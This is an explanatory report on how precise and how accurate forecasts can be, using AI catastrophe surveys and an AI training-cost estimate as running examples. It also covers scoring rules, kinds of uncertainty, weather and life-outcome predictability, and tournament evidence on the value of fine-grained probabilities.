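# Precision and Accuracy in Forecasts of AI Risks and Costs

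## What precision and accuracy mean for a forecast

Precision is how specific a forecast is, and accuracy is how close forecasts come to what happens. In ordinary speech people use the words almost interchangeably, and they easily mistake an exact figure for a well-founded one. The difference matters because much of the public argument about artificial intelligence relies on exact figures for things that nobody has observed.

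In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies forecasts, asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines that as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answer (the middle one when all are ranked) was 5% by 2100, according to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The summary looks reliable, since its expert figures for nearer dates, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, match those in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

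The other figure is a cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power and money behind AI systems, estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training, the long computation that produced its language model Grok 4.

The 5% is precise to one percentage point at best, and people who answer such questions often round to the nearest five, so it may stand for anything from about 3% to 7%. Its accuracy is much harder to judge. The $490 million estimate looks easier to judge for both precision and accuracy, because xAI spent a definite sum and someone with access to its accounts could find out how far off the estimate is.

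### Granularity and interval width

For a probability, precision usually means granularity, or how finely the forecaster states it. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes this by dividing the range from 0% to 100% into bins. A forecaster who may use any whole percentage has 101 bins. The standard vocabulary of the US intelligence agencies, which runs from "remote" to "almost certain", has seven. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence make three, and "we judge that" alone makes two, because it conveys only that the analyst thinks the statement is more likely true than false.

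The catastrophe survey produced finer numbers than any of these. insider.gr also gives medians of 2.4% by 2100 and 0.88% by 2050 for superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The second decimal place means little. The median of an even number of answers is the midpoint of the middle two, so 0.88% may be a result of averaging rather than of anyone's ability to distinguish 0.88% from 0.9%.

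For a quantity such as a cost, the relevant kind of precision is how narrow an interval the forecaster gives, together with the probability that the true value lies inside it. Epoch AI multiplies an estimated 246 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) by a rental price with a narrow 90% interval of $1.90 to $2.20. This gives a total of roughly $470 million to $540 million.

The other factor, the number of chip-hours, rests largely on public statements from xAI. Epoch AI calls these statements "often vague" and reports "significant uncertainty". If the true number of hours were 30% higher, the cost would be about $640 million, far outside the range that the price alone suggests. Epoch AI also calculated the cost from the purchase price of the chips, their loss of value over time and the cost of power, and again arrived at $490 million. This agreement gives some support to the price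 but less to the amount of computing, because both calculations draw on the same assumptions about the training run.

A forecast can give a granular probability and still have a very wide interval, as in "There is an 87% chance that the cost lies between $100 million and $2 billion."

Neither kind of precision guarantees accuracy. In late 2025 the same institute asked its panel what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the best AI system would solve in 2026. The median expert's answer was 14%. A single value with no range is as precise as a forecast of a quantity can be, but this one was too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that performance exceeded most of the forecasters' near-term expectations.

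According to Friedman and colleagues, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 would succeed at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took that to mean favourable odds, and the invasion failed. Had the Joint Chiefs written "more likely to fail than to succeed", their forecast would have been coarse, with only two bins, but right. "A fair chance" was worse than coarse because the reader could not tell which bin they meant.

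### Scoring probabilities

To measure the accuracy of probabilities, forecasters need a rule that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The most common one is the Brier score. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract it from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

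Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a 60% forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2018. He stayed in office, so the forecast would score (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. If he had fallen, it would have scored (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

Because the score squares the difference between forecast and outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 60% and reports it expects a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Rounding up to 100% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.40, and reporting 50% gives 0.25, also slightly worse.

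The score means little until it covers many forecasts. The Joint Chiefs' 30% scores 0.09, since the invasion failed. Rounding it to 25%, the middle of the lower of two bins, discards detail but improves the score to about 0.06. We can't tell from this one case whether detail is worth having in general.

A good Brier score depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The table shows three invented forecasters who judge the same 100 events, of which 40 happen.

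| Forecaster | Stated probability | Events | Happened | Observed frequency | Brier score, all 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0.15 |
| | 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% | |
| Omar | 40% | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.24 |
| Lena | 2% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0.18 |
| | 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | |

Ruth and Omar are both perfectly calibrated. But Omar knows only the base rate, the share of such events that happen, and he repeats it for every event, so nobody could use his forecasts to decide which of the 100 events to prepare for. Ruth separates the likelier events from the less likely ones. She uses only two numbers, so her forecasts are coarse, but they are still the most accurate of the three.

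Lena sorts the events exactly as Ruth does but states probabilities too extreme for what she knows, which is one form of overprecision (the other is giving ranges that are too narrow). Her calibration is poor, but she still scores better than Omar because her knowledge of the events helps her score more than the exaggeration hurts it. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of skill, since a forecaster can easily achieve it with uninformative forecasts.

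The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, with the minus sign dropped so that lower is again better. The two scores mostly agree in the middle of the scale but differ greatly near 0% and 100%, where many forecasts of catastrophe lie.

For the period to 2030, the median superforecaster in the catastrophe survey gave a probability of 0.1% and the median expert 0.3%. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores will differ by 0.000008. If one does, their Brier scores will still be almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.994, while their logarithmic scores will be 6.9 and 5.8. A forecast of one in a million would get a logarithmic score of 13.8, and a forecast of zero would get an infinite penalty. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the data that Friedman and colleagues analysed.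 The logarithmic rule cannot handle those without some adjustment, so they used the Brier score as their main measure.

### What one outcome can settle

Suppose an analyst gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and the candidate loses. The analyst may have judged badly or been unlucky, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. Friedman and colleagues point out that it is hard to say how much of each was involved. A single outcome can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

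Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, and superforecasters put it at 2.4%. If the century ends without one, neither forecast will be refuted. That outcome would be very weak evidence for the lower figure, since the superforecasters gave it a probability of 97.6% and the experts 95%, a ratio of about 1.03. A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by a factor of about two, which is also far from proof.

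Forecasts of extinction, often called P(doom) for "probability of doom", are even harder to check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Someone who puts that chance a little above 10% still expects humanity to survive, so survival would not show that the forecast was wrong. If AI does kill everyone, nobody will be left to check it.

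People can score the same forecaster on many other questions with known answers and hope that skill on those carries over to the one that matters, though it may not.

A cost estimate is easier to check because the outcome is itself a quantity. If xAI's accounts showed a cost of $600 million, Epoch AI's estimate would be $110 million too low. That one comparison would not show whether the method is good in general. A single miss would not discredit a 90% interval either, since one in ten such intervals should miss.

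The estimate also has to be compared with a figure that covers the same costs. The $490 million covers hardware and power. In a separate analysis of the cost of developing leading AI models, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47–67% of the total, research and development staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%. A company's own figure for the cost of a model might include salaries, so it could be much higher than an estimate of this kind even if the estimate were correct.

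### Randomness and ignorance

Why a forecast is uncertain matters as much as how uncertain it is. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone who has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, has to estimate the chance of rolling a star.

There are at least three sensible answers, depending on what exactly the question is:

- One side in six certainly has a star, so the evidence firmly supports 1/6.
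- One of the three visible sides has a star, and if the hidden ones are like them, the chance is 1/3.
- Up to four sides could have a star, so the chance could be as high as 4/6.

(Lohn's names for the first and last of these measures are Belief and Plausibility.)

The roll is uncertain in two ways. Which side lands face up is a matter of chance, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty. We also don't know what the hidden sides look like, which is epistemic uncertainty. Turning the die over removes the epistemic part of the expected error but leaves the aleatory part. If all three hidden sides turn out to be blank, for example, we know that the chance of a star is exactly 1/6, but the next roll is still random.

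Adding decimal places makes a forecast neither more precise nor more accurate. Writing 1/3 as 33.33% adds digits that come from the division and contain no information about the hidden sides.

Lohn thinks that ignorance is by far the larger part of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes. Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes. The expert panel's answers fit this view. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and "rapid" that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. By the end of 2030 people will know roughly which has happened, and many experts would presumably then change their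 estimates a lot.

The uncertainty about Grok 4's training cost is simpler because it has no aleatory part. The money has already been spent, so all the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate comes from not having seen the accounts. The uncertainty about a future model's training cost has both parts, because chip prices can change and training runs can fail in ways that no one could have known beforehand.

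## Which uncertainty analysis can remove and which it cannot

Analysis can improve a forecast only up to a point, and for a probability we can work out where that point lies. Let q be the chance of an event given all the information that anyone could obtain at the time of the forecast, and let p be the probability that the forecaster states. With probability q the event happens, and the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not happen, and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

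q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²

Adding and subtracting q² turns this into

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The quantity q(1 − q) is the irreducible uncertainty. It does not contain p, so nothing the forecaster does with the available information can change it. The quantity (p − q)² is avoidable error, and good enough analysis would bring it down to zero. For an event with a true chance of 30%, the figures are:

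| Stated probability | Irreducible uncertainty | Avoidable error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 35% | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

If the true probability of an event is 30%, moving a forecast from 50% to 35% removes about 94% of the avoidable error in the expected Brier score. Moving from 35% to exactly 30% improves the score by only about 1%. Even a perfect analyst expects a score of 0.21, which is not much better than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50%.

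Squaring makes the avoidable error look small when the event is rare. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were the experts' 5%, the superforecasters' 2.4% would be too low by about half, but this error would add less than 0.001 to an irreducible expected Brier score of 0.0475. The error might matter far more to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention than it does to the score.

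New information changes q, the probability of the event, itself. Suppose a new test shows that half of the events with a 30% chance really have a 10% chance and the other half 50%. The irreducible uncertainty, q(1 − q), is then 0.09 for the first half and 0.25 for the second, or 0.17 on average, down from 0.21. The forecaster does better overall, although the events in the 50% group are harder to predict than they seemed.

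Whether uncertainty can be reduced depends largely on what information the forecaster can obtain. Omar, the invented forecaster who gave every event a 40% chance, scored 0.24, while Ruth, who could tell which events were likelier, scored 0.15. The difference of 0.09 was avoidable error if Omar could have learned what Ruth knew, and irreducible for him if he could not. Irreducible uncertainty is therefore broader than aleatory uncertainty, because it also includes uncertainty about facts that exist but that the forecaster cannot learn in time.

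The same split works for quantities such as a school grade or a cost. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides the expected squared error of a prediction into "irreducible error", which is the variance of the outcome among people who look identical in the data, and "learning error", which is the squared distance between the prediction and those people's average outcome. Irreducible error depends on the data used, so measuring something extra may lower it.

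### Small errors that grow

Weather is a well-known example of a system that obeys physical laws but is hard to predict far ahead. The limit is usually put at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained the limit by what people now call the butterfly effect.

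Meteorologists never know the starting state of the atmosphere exactly, and in Lorenz's account this limits how far ahead they can forecast, however good their instruments. Errors at small scales, such as a misplaced thundercloud, grow much faster than errors at large scales and then spread to those larger scales. Halving the starting error might then extend the forecast by one day, halving it again by half a day, then a quarter, so that the total gain never exceeds two days. If errors simply doubled every few days, each halving would add the same number of days, and good enough instruments could extend forecasts without limit. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate by Zhang and colleagues that cutting the starting error of current forecasts to a tenth would extend their skill at middle latitudes to about 15 days.

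Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model that lets researchers calculate how a small change in the starting state would alter the forecast. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to shrink the difference. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases that they adjusted over a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful by the common standard for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for up to 33 days.

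Nobody could have issued those forecasts in 2020, because the adjustments to the starting states relied on the weather of the following weeks. The adjustments were also about as large as meteorologists' normal errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, so forecasters probably could not have identified the better starting states from that day's observations. The result shows that some starting states allow skillful forecasts a month ahead, at least for GraphCast, but not whether anyone can find them in time.

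Some of the month of skill may also come from adjustments that compensated for GraphCast's own faults rather than correcting errors in the starting state. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted starting states into Pangu-Weather, a different machine-learning model, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone, adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters instead, and got a similar improvement. When they accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both models, the gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, so it seems possible to partly separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model.

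Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. Machine-learning weather models lack the butterfly effect, so very small changes to their starting state grow slowly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They compared two versions of Pangu-Weather, one that moves forward 24 hours at a time and one that moves forward one hour at a time and whose training data include faster changes. Small errors grew much more quickly in the one-hour version, and its forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

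If they are right, slow error growth in a model is poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere. But Vonich and Hakim, who compared their forecasts with real weather, suspect that small-scale errors affect the large scales less than Lorenz thought. Two weeks is still a reasonable guess at how far ahead forecasters can predict with the information they can get, though it looks less like a fixed natural limit than it used to. Pangu-Weather's 9.3 days is well short of that, so better observations and better models may still add several days.

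### Chance and missing facts

Researchers have no equations for a child's progress through school, so they have to look for the limits of prediction by trying to predict it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, including a child's average school grade at age 15. The teams had 12,942 items of information about each child's life up to age nine, and 2,121 cases with known grades to train their models on.

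The best model reached an R² of 0.19 for grades. R² is the share of the variance in the outcome that a model explains, where 0 means it does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. With 81% of the variance unexplained, the model's typical error was about 90% as large as the error from guessing the average grade for every child.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² compares Brier scores for the yes-or-no outcomes. About 6% of the families in the training data had experienced eviction. Giving every family a 6% chance would produce an expected Brier score of about 0.056, which looks excellent, but this forecast would not identify any family at particular risk, and its R² would be zero.

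Salganik and colleagues found that the best models only slightly outperformed a simple benchmark. The size of the error depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique they used, so a more sophisticated method probably would not have helped much. Because all the teams worked from the same data, we can't tell whether the errors came from chance or from missing information.

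Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. Some of the prediction errors came from events after age nine. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and the girl dropped out of school. For a boy the researchers call Charles, the model predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4. He reported 1.75 for a term when he attended an online school from the basement and often played video games.

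In other cases the survey could have recorded the relevant facts but missed them. An elderly neighbour used to get one girl ready for school every morning, and the girl's average was 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04. Another girl chose the lowest available answer, "not very close", to describe her relationship with her mother, which involved physical fights and calls to the police. Her average was 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71.

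Data on more families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. More facts about each family would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because fewer families would share any given combination of answers. Even a linear model with only 1,000 facts and their pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters to estimate. With 2,121 training cases, the learning error must have been considerable, so we can't attribute all of the unexplained 81% to chance.

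Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often Twitter users would pass on a tweet containing a link, using only facts available before its author posted it. They had 852 million tweets from February 2015, trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Facts about the content explained less than 5% of the variance, and basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, explained about 20%. Adding the author's past success raised this to 42%, or 48% among tweets with complete data. Other information added almost nothing, and past success alone explained nearly as much as all the information combined.

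An unmeasured variable could still cause a plateau like this, so Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users in which posts spread at random between users. When all posts were equally infectious, a forecaster who knew exactly who had posted each one and how infectious it was could explain at most about 93% of the variance. When infectiousness varied by 15% between posts, the maximum fell to 60%, even though the forecaster still knew every value exactly. This is probably because the more infectious posts sometimes spread very widely and sometimes hardly at all.

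The explained share was lower when infectiousness was known only roughly. In one version of the simulation, increasing the error in that estimate from 20% to 30% reduced the explained share from 80% to under 60%. These upper limits come from a simplified model, and the real ones for Twitter may be higher or lower. But the simulation shows that a large share can remain unexplained even when no information is missing.

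Watching a post for a few hours makes its final reach much easier to predict, just as a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings. Waiting lowers the irreducible uncertainty because it provides information that did not exist before. A studio deciding whether to make a film cannot use opening-weekend figures, because it has to decide before they exist.

### Outcomes that change under the forecast

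Some forecasts change the outcomes they predict. After the bad term, Charles's mother stopped him from working in the basement, and his grades recovered. If she had seen an accurate forecast of 1.75 before the term began, she might have acted sooner and made the forecast wrong.

Sometimes any unconditional probability that forecasters publish will be inaccurate, because people's response to it changes the risk. Suppose a town evacuates whenever officials announce a chance above 50% that a flood will kill someone, and the chance of a death is 10% with an evacuation and 80% without one. Any published figure above 50% is then much too high, and any figure of 50% or less is much too low. The officials can give an accurate forecast by publishing both conditional figures.

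If governments believed a high estimate of AI risk, they could take precautions that lowered the risk. The size of such effects is hard to measure because nobody sees what would have happened without the forecast.

The process that produces the outcome can also change for reasons unrelated to any forecast. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, so on a graph with logarithmic axes, the frequency of attacks falls in a straight line as deaths rise. Extending that line to the whole of humanity gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause human extinction in the next 50 years.

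titotal advises against taking this number seriously, partly because the line extends so far beyond the data and partly because its slope did not stay the same. The exponent that describes it varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Between attacks that kill 10 people and attacks that kill 10,000, the steeper slope reduces the frequency about 30,000 times more than the shallower one does. Better records of past attacks would give us the old slopes more exactly, but the slope for the next 50 years might be different again.

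### When the argument itself may be wrong

Analysts arrive at a probability by way of a theory, a model and some calculations, and any of these may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the probability is very small. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument in a risk report is sound. The report can only give the probability of X if A is true. The reader wants to know the probability of X, which is

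P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and we think that even then the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand. This gives

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If a refined calculation lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the overall probability would still be about one in a million.

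Most arguments probably have more than a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. Physicists have also made large errors. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay heats its interior.

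Their closest example concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. A safety analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had been operating for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

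An obvious objection is that P(X | not A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest term to estimate, and the answer depends on it heavily. With the report's figure and the chance of a flaw as before:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
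| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

But a reader who accepts the report's estimate of one in a billion is also guessing that the chance of catastrophe would be far below one in a million even if the argument failed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people who have to decide can't avoid rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

There may be good reasons to choose a low value. A mistake in a safety argument does not make an accelerator dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the mistake they had found, their new limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny probability is unsupported than for supplying a replacement.

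The Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared would create a black hole, is an extreme case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the reasoning behind such an estimate had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in 10 billion, this would add 10⁻¹⁴ to the risk, which is 10²⁶ times as large as 10⁻⁴⁰.

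A second, independent argument helps far more than extra digits. If each of two arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other assumptions unchanged, the overall risk in the example falls from about one in a million to about two in a billion. This works only if the arguments are independent, since two arguments that rely on the same theory can fail together.

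A small chance that an argument is flawed makes almost no difference to a moderate probability. Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are usually moderate, but the reasoning behind them is much more likely to be wrong than a calculation in physics. Suppose someone calculates a 5% risk, but the argument has an even chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 30%. The overall risk is then between about 2.6% and 17.5%.

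### Errors that multiply

Many estimates are the product of several factors. For instance, the cost of a long computation is the number of chips times the hours they run times the hourly price per chip. Suppose an analyst's best guesses multiply to $100 million, and each factor has a 90% interval from half to twice the best guess.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the three errors are independent and roughly normal on the logarithmic scale, high guesses for one factor partly cancel low guesses for another. Their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the interval on that scale is √3 times as wide as for a single factor. The total is therefore uncertain by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, either way, and the 90% interval runs from about $30 million to $330 million.

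If the errors move together, none of them cancel, so the factor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the interval runs from $12.5 million to $800 million. This could happen if the analyst took all three figures from a single company announcement that exaggerated them. With ten figures, the factor is about 9 if the errors are independent and 1,024 if they move together.

Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the most uncertain factor. If one of the three is uncertain by a factor of 4 and the others by only 1.2, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 4.1. Learning the two better-known factors exactly would reduce this only to 4.0. This is why the narrow interval for rental prices did so little to narrow Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

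Splitting a question into parts helps when people know the parts better than the whole. Suppose a direct guess at the total would be uncertain by a factor of 10. Multiplying estimates of three parts gives a less uncertain total if their errors are independent and each estimate is uncertain by less than a factor of about 3.8. If the errors are fully correlated, each estimate has to be within a factor of about 2.2. Splitting also shows where two analysts disagree and which part they should study next.

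Breaking a forecast into parts does harm when the parts are also guesses, or when the analyst ignores the links between them. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage has shown strengths that will help him in the next. If Trump had a 50% chance at the first stage and an 80% chance at each of the other five, his overall chance would have been about 16%.

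Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that the 2% estimate was wrong, but Silver later accepted that his reasoning was flawed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published attempts to quantify risks tend to neglect such dependencies, which matters for multi-step models of AI catastrophe. A chain of steps also describes only one route to the outcome. If there are others, multiplying the steps' probabilities will give too low an estimate, even if each probability is right.

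### Six levels of treating uncertainty

An analyst who knows about these problems still has to decide how much uncertainty to report. In 1996 the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished six levels of detail, numbered 0 to 5. The table illustrates them with a hypothetical dam in an earthquake zone.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard and the ways things could fail | An earthquake could breach the dam |
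| 1 | The worst case | A breach at night with a full reservoir kills 20,000 people |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The worst flood that engineers consider realistic kills 5,000 |
| 3 | A best estimate | The most likely kind of breach kills 300 |
| 4 | One curve of probabilities | The yearly chance of more than 10 deaths, more than 100, and so on |
| 5 | Several such curves | A separate curve for each theory about the local earthquakes, with a weight for each theory |

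A higher level takes more work and isn't always worth it. If the owner can remove the hazard cheaply, level 0 is enough. The single estimates this report covers usually belong to level 3 or are averages taken from level 4.

At level 4 the analyst combines chance and ignorance in one curve, and at level 5 shows them separately. Suppose a northern and a southern dam have the same curve at level 4. Geologists agree about the earthquakes near the northern dam, so its risk is almost entirely due to chance. Near the southern dam, half of them think the fault is inactive and half think it is active. A survey of that fault could change the southern estimate a lot, while another survey in the north would change the northern estimate very little. The owner can see this from the separate curves at level 5 before paying for either survey.

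## Forecasting tournaments: are finer probabilities more accurate?

If the true probability is 30%, changing a forecast from 35% to 30% barely improves its expected score, so we might doubt whether such fine distinctions contain any information. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction" (quoted in Friedman et al.). He thinks the analyst is relying on gut feeling either way.

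To test whether finer probabilities are more accurate, Friedman and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They gave numerical probabilities and could revise them until the question closed. Each year the project named the top 2% of performers superforecasters.

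### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues made the forecasts coarser after the fact and measured how much accuracy this cost:

1. They calculated the average Brier score of a group of forecasters, such as the superforecasters, on each question.
2. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin.
3. They scored the rounded forecasts in the same way.
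4. They worked out by what percentage the group's score on each question had changed, and took the mean and the median over all the questions.

Seven equal bins have midpoints of about 7%, 21%, 36%, 50%, 64%, 79% and 93%. With three bins the only possible forecasts are 17%, 50% and 83%, and with two they are 25% and 75%.

They compared questions rather than single forecasts because people who answer the same question read the same news and face the same outcome, so a thousand forecasts on one election provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests. This cuts the sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions, so a difference has to be fairly consistent across questions to be significant.

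The table gives the mean increase in the Brier score after rounding, with the median in brackets.

| Group | Mean Brier score before rounding | Official 2015 scale | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
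| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Two or three bins are too few, even for untrained people working alone. With seven bins, most of the loss in accuracy disappears in every group, but superforecasters still lose far more than the others.

The superforecasters' percentage changes look dramatic partly because their scores start so low. Suppose a superforecaster gives one event a 2% chance and it does not happen, and gives another a 60% chance and it does. The Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.16. With two bins, the forecasts become 25% and 75%, and both score 0.0625. The first score is about 15,500% worse and the second is 61% better, so scores worsen by a mean of more than 7,700%, even though the average score improves from 0.080 to 0.0625.

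The 562% must be an average of this kind, because a 562% increase in the superforecasters' mean score of 0.093 would give about 0.62, and a forecast of 25% or 75% can never score worse than 0.5625. The medians better reflect a typical question, and they still show superforecasters losing several times as much as other people.

The placement of category boundaries can matter as much as the number of categories. The official scale, which the US Director of National Intelligence introduced in 2015, also has seven categories, but its end categories are narrow: "remote" stops at 5%. A 2% forecast therefore moves to about 3% instead of 7%, and the superforecasters' mean loss falls from 40.4% to 6.1%. To make room, the scale has wider categories for "likely" and "unlikely", which reduces accuracy somewhat in those ranges.

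Rounding forecasts to the official scale causes small but widespread losses in accuracy. In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, an earlier draft with 288 questions, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) found that this rounding made scores worse on 72% of questions. Rounding to two or three bins made them worse on 86%.

### Probabilities near 0% and 100%

Rounding affects superforecasters most at the ends of the scale. When they gave a probability below about 14%, moving it to the middle of the lowest of seven equal bins raised their Brier scores by 85.8% on average, with a median of 32.2%. For forecasts near 50%, the mean increase was only 1.8%. (The top of the scale gives the same results as the bottom, because a 5% chance that something happens is a 95% chance that it doesn't.)

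For all forecasters together, rounding the lowest probabilities worsened the Brier score by 3.4% on average but improved the median by 0.5%, so forecasts on a typical question became slightly more accurate. With logarithmic scoring, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved the score by 1.1% on average and the median by 7.5%.

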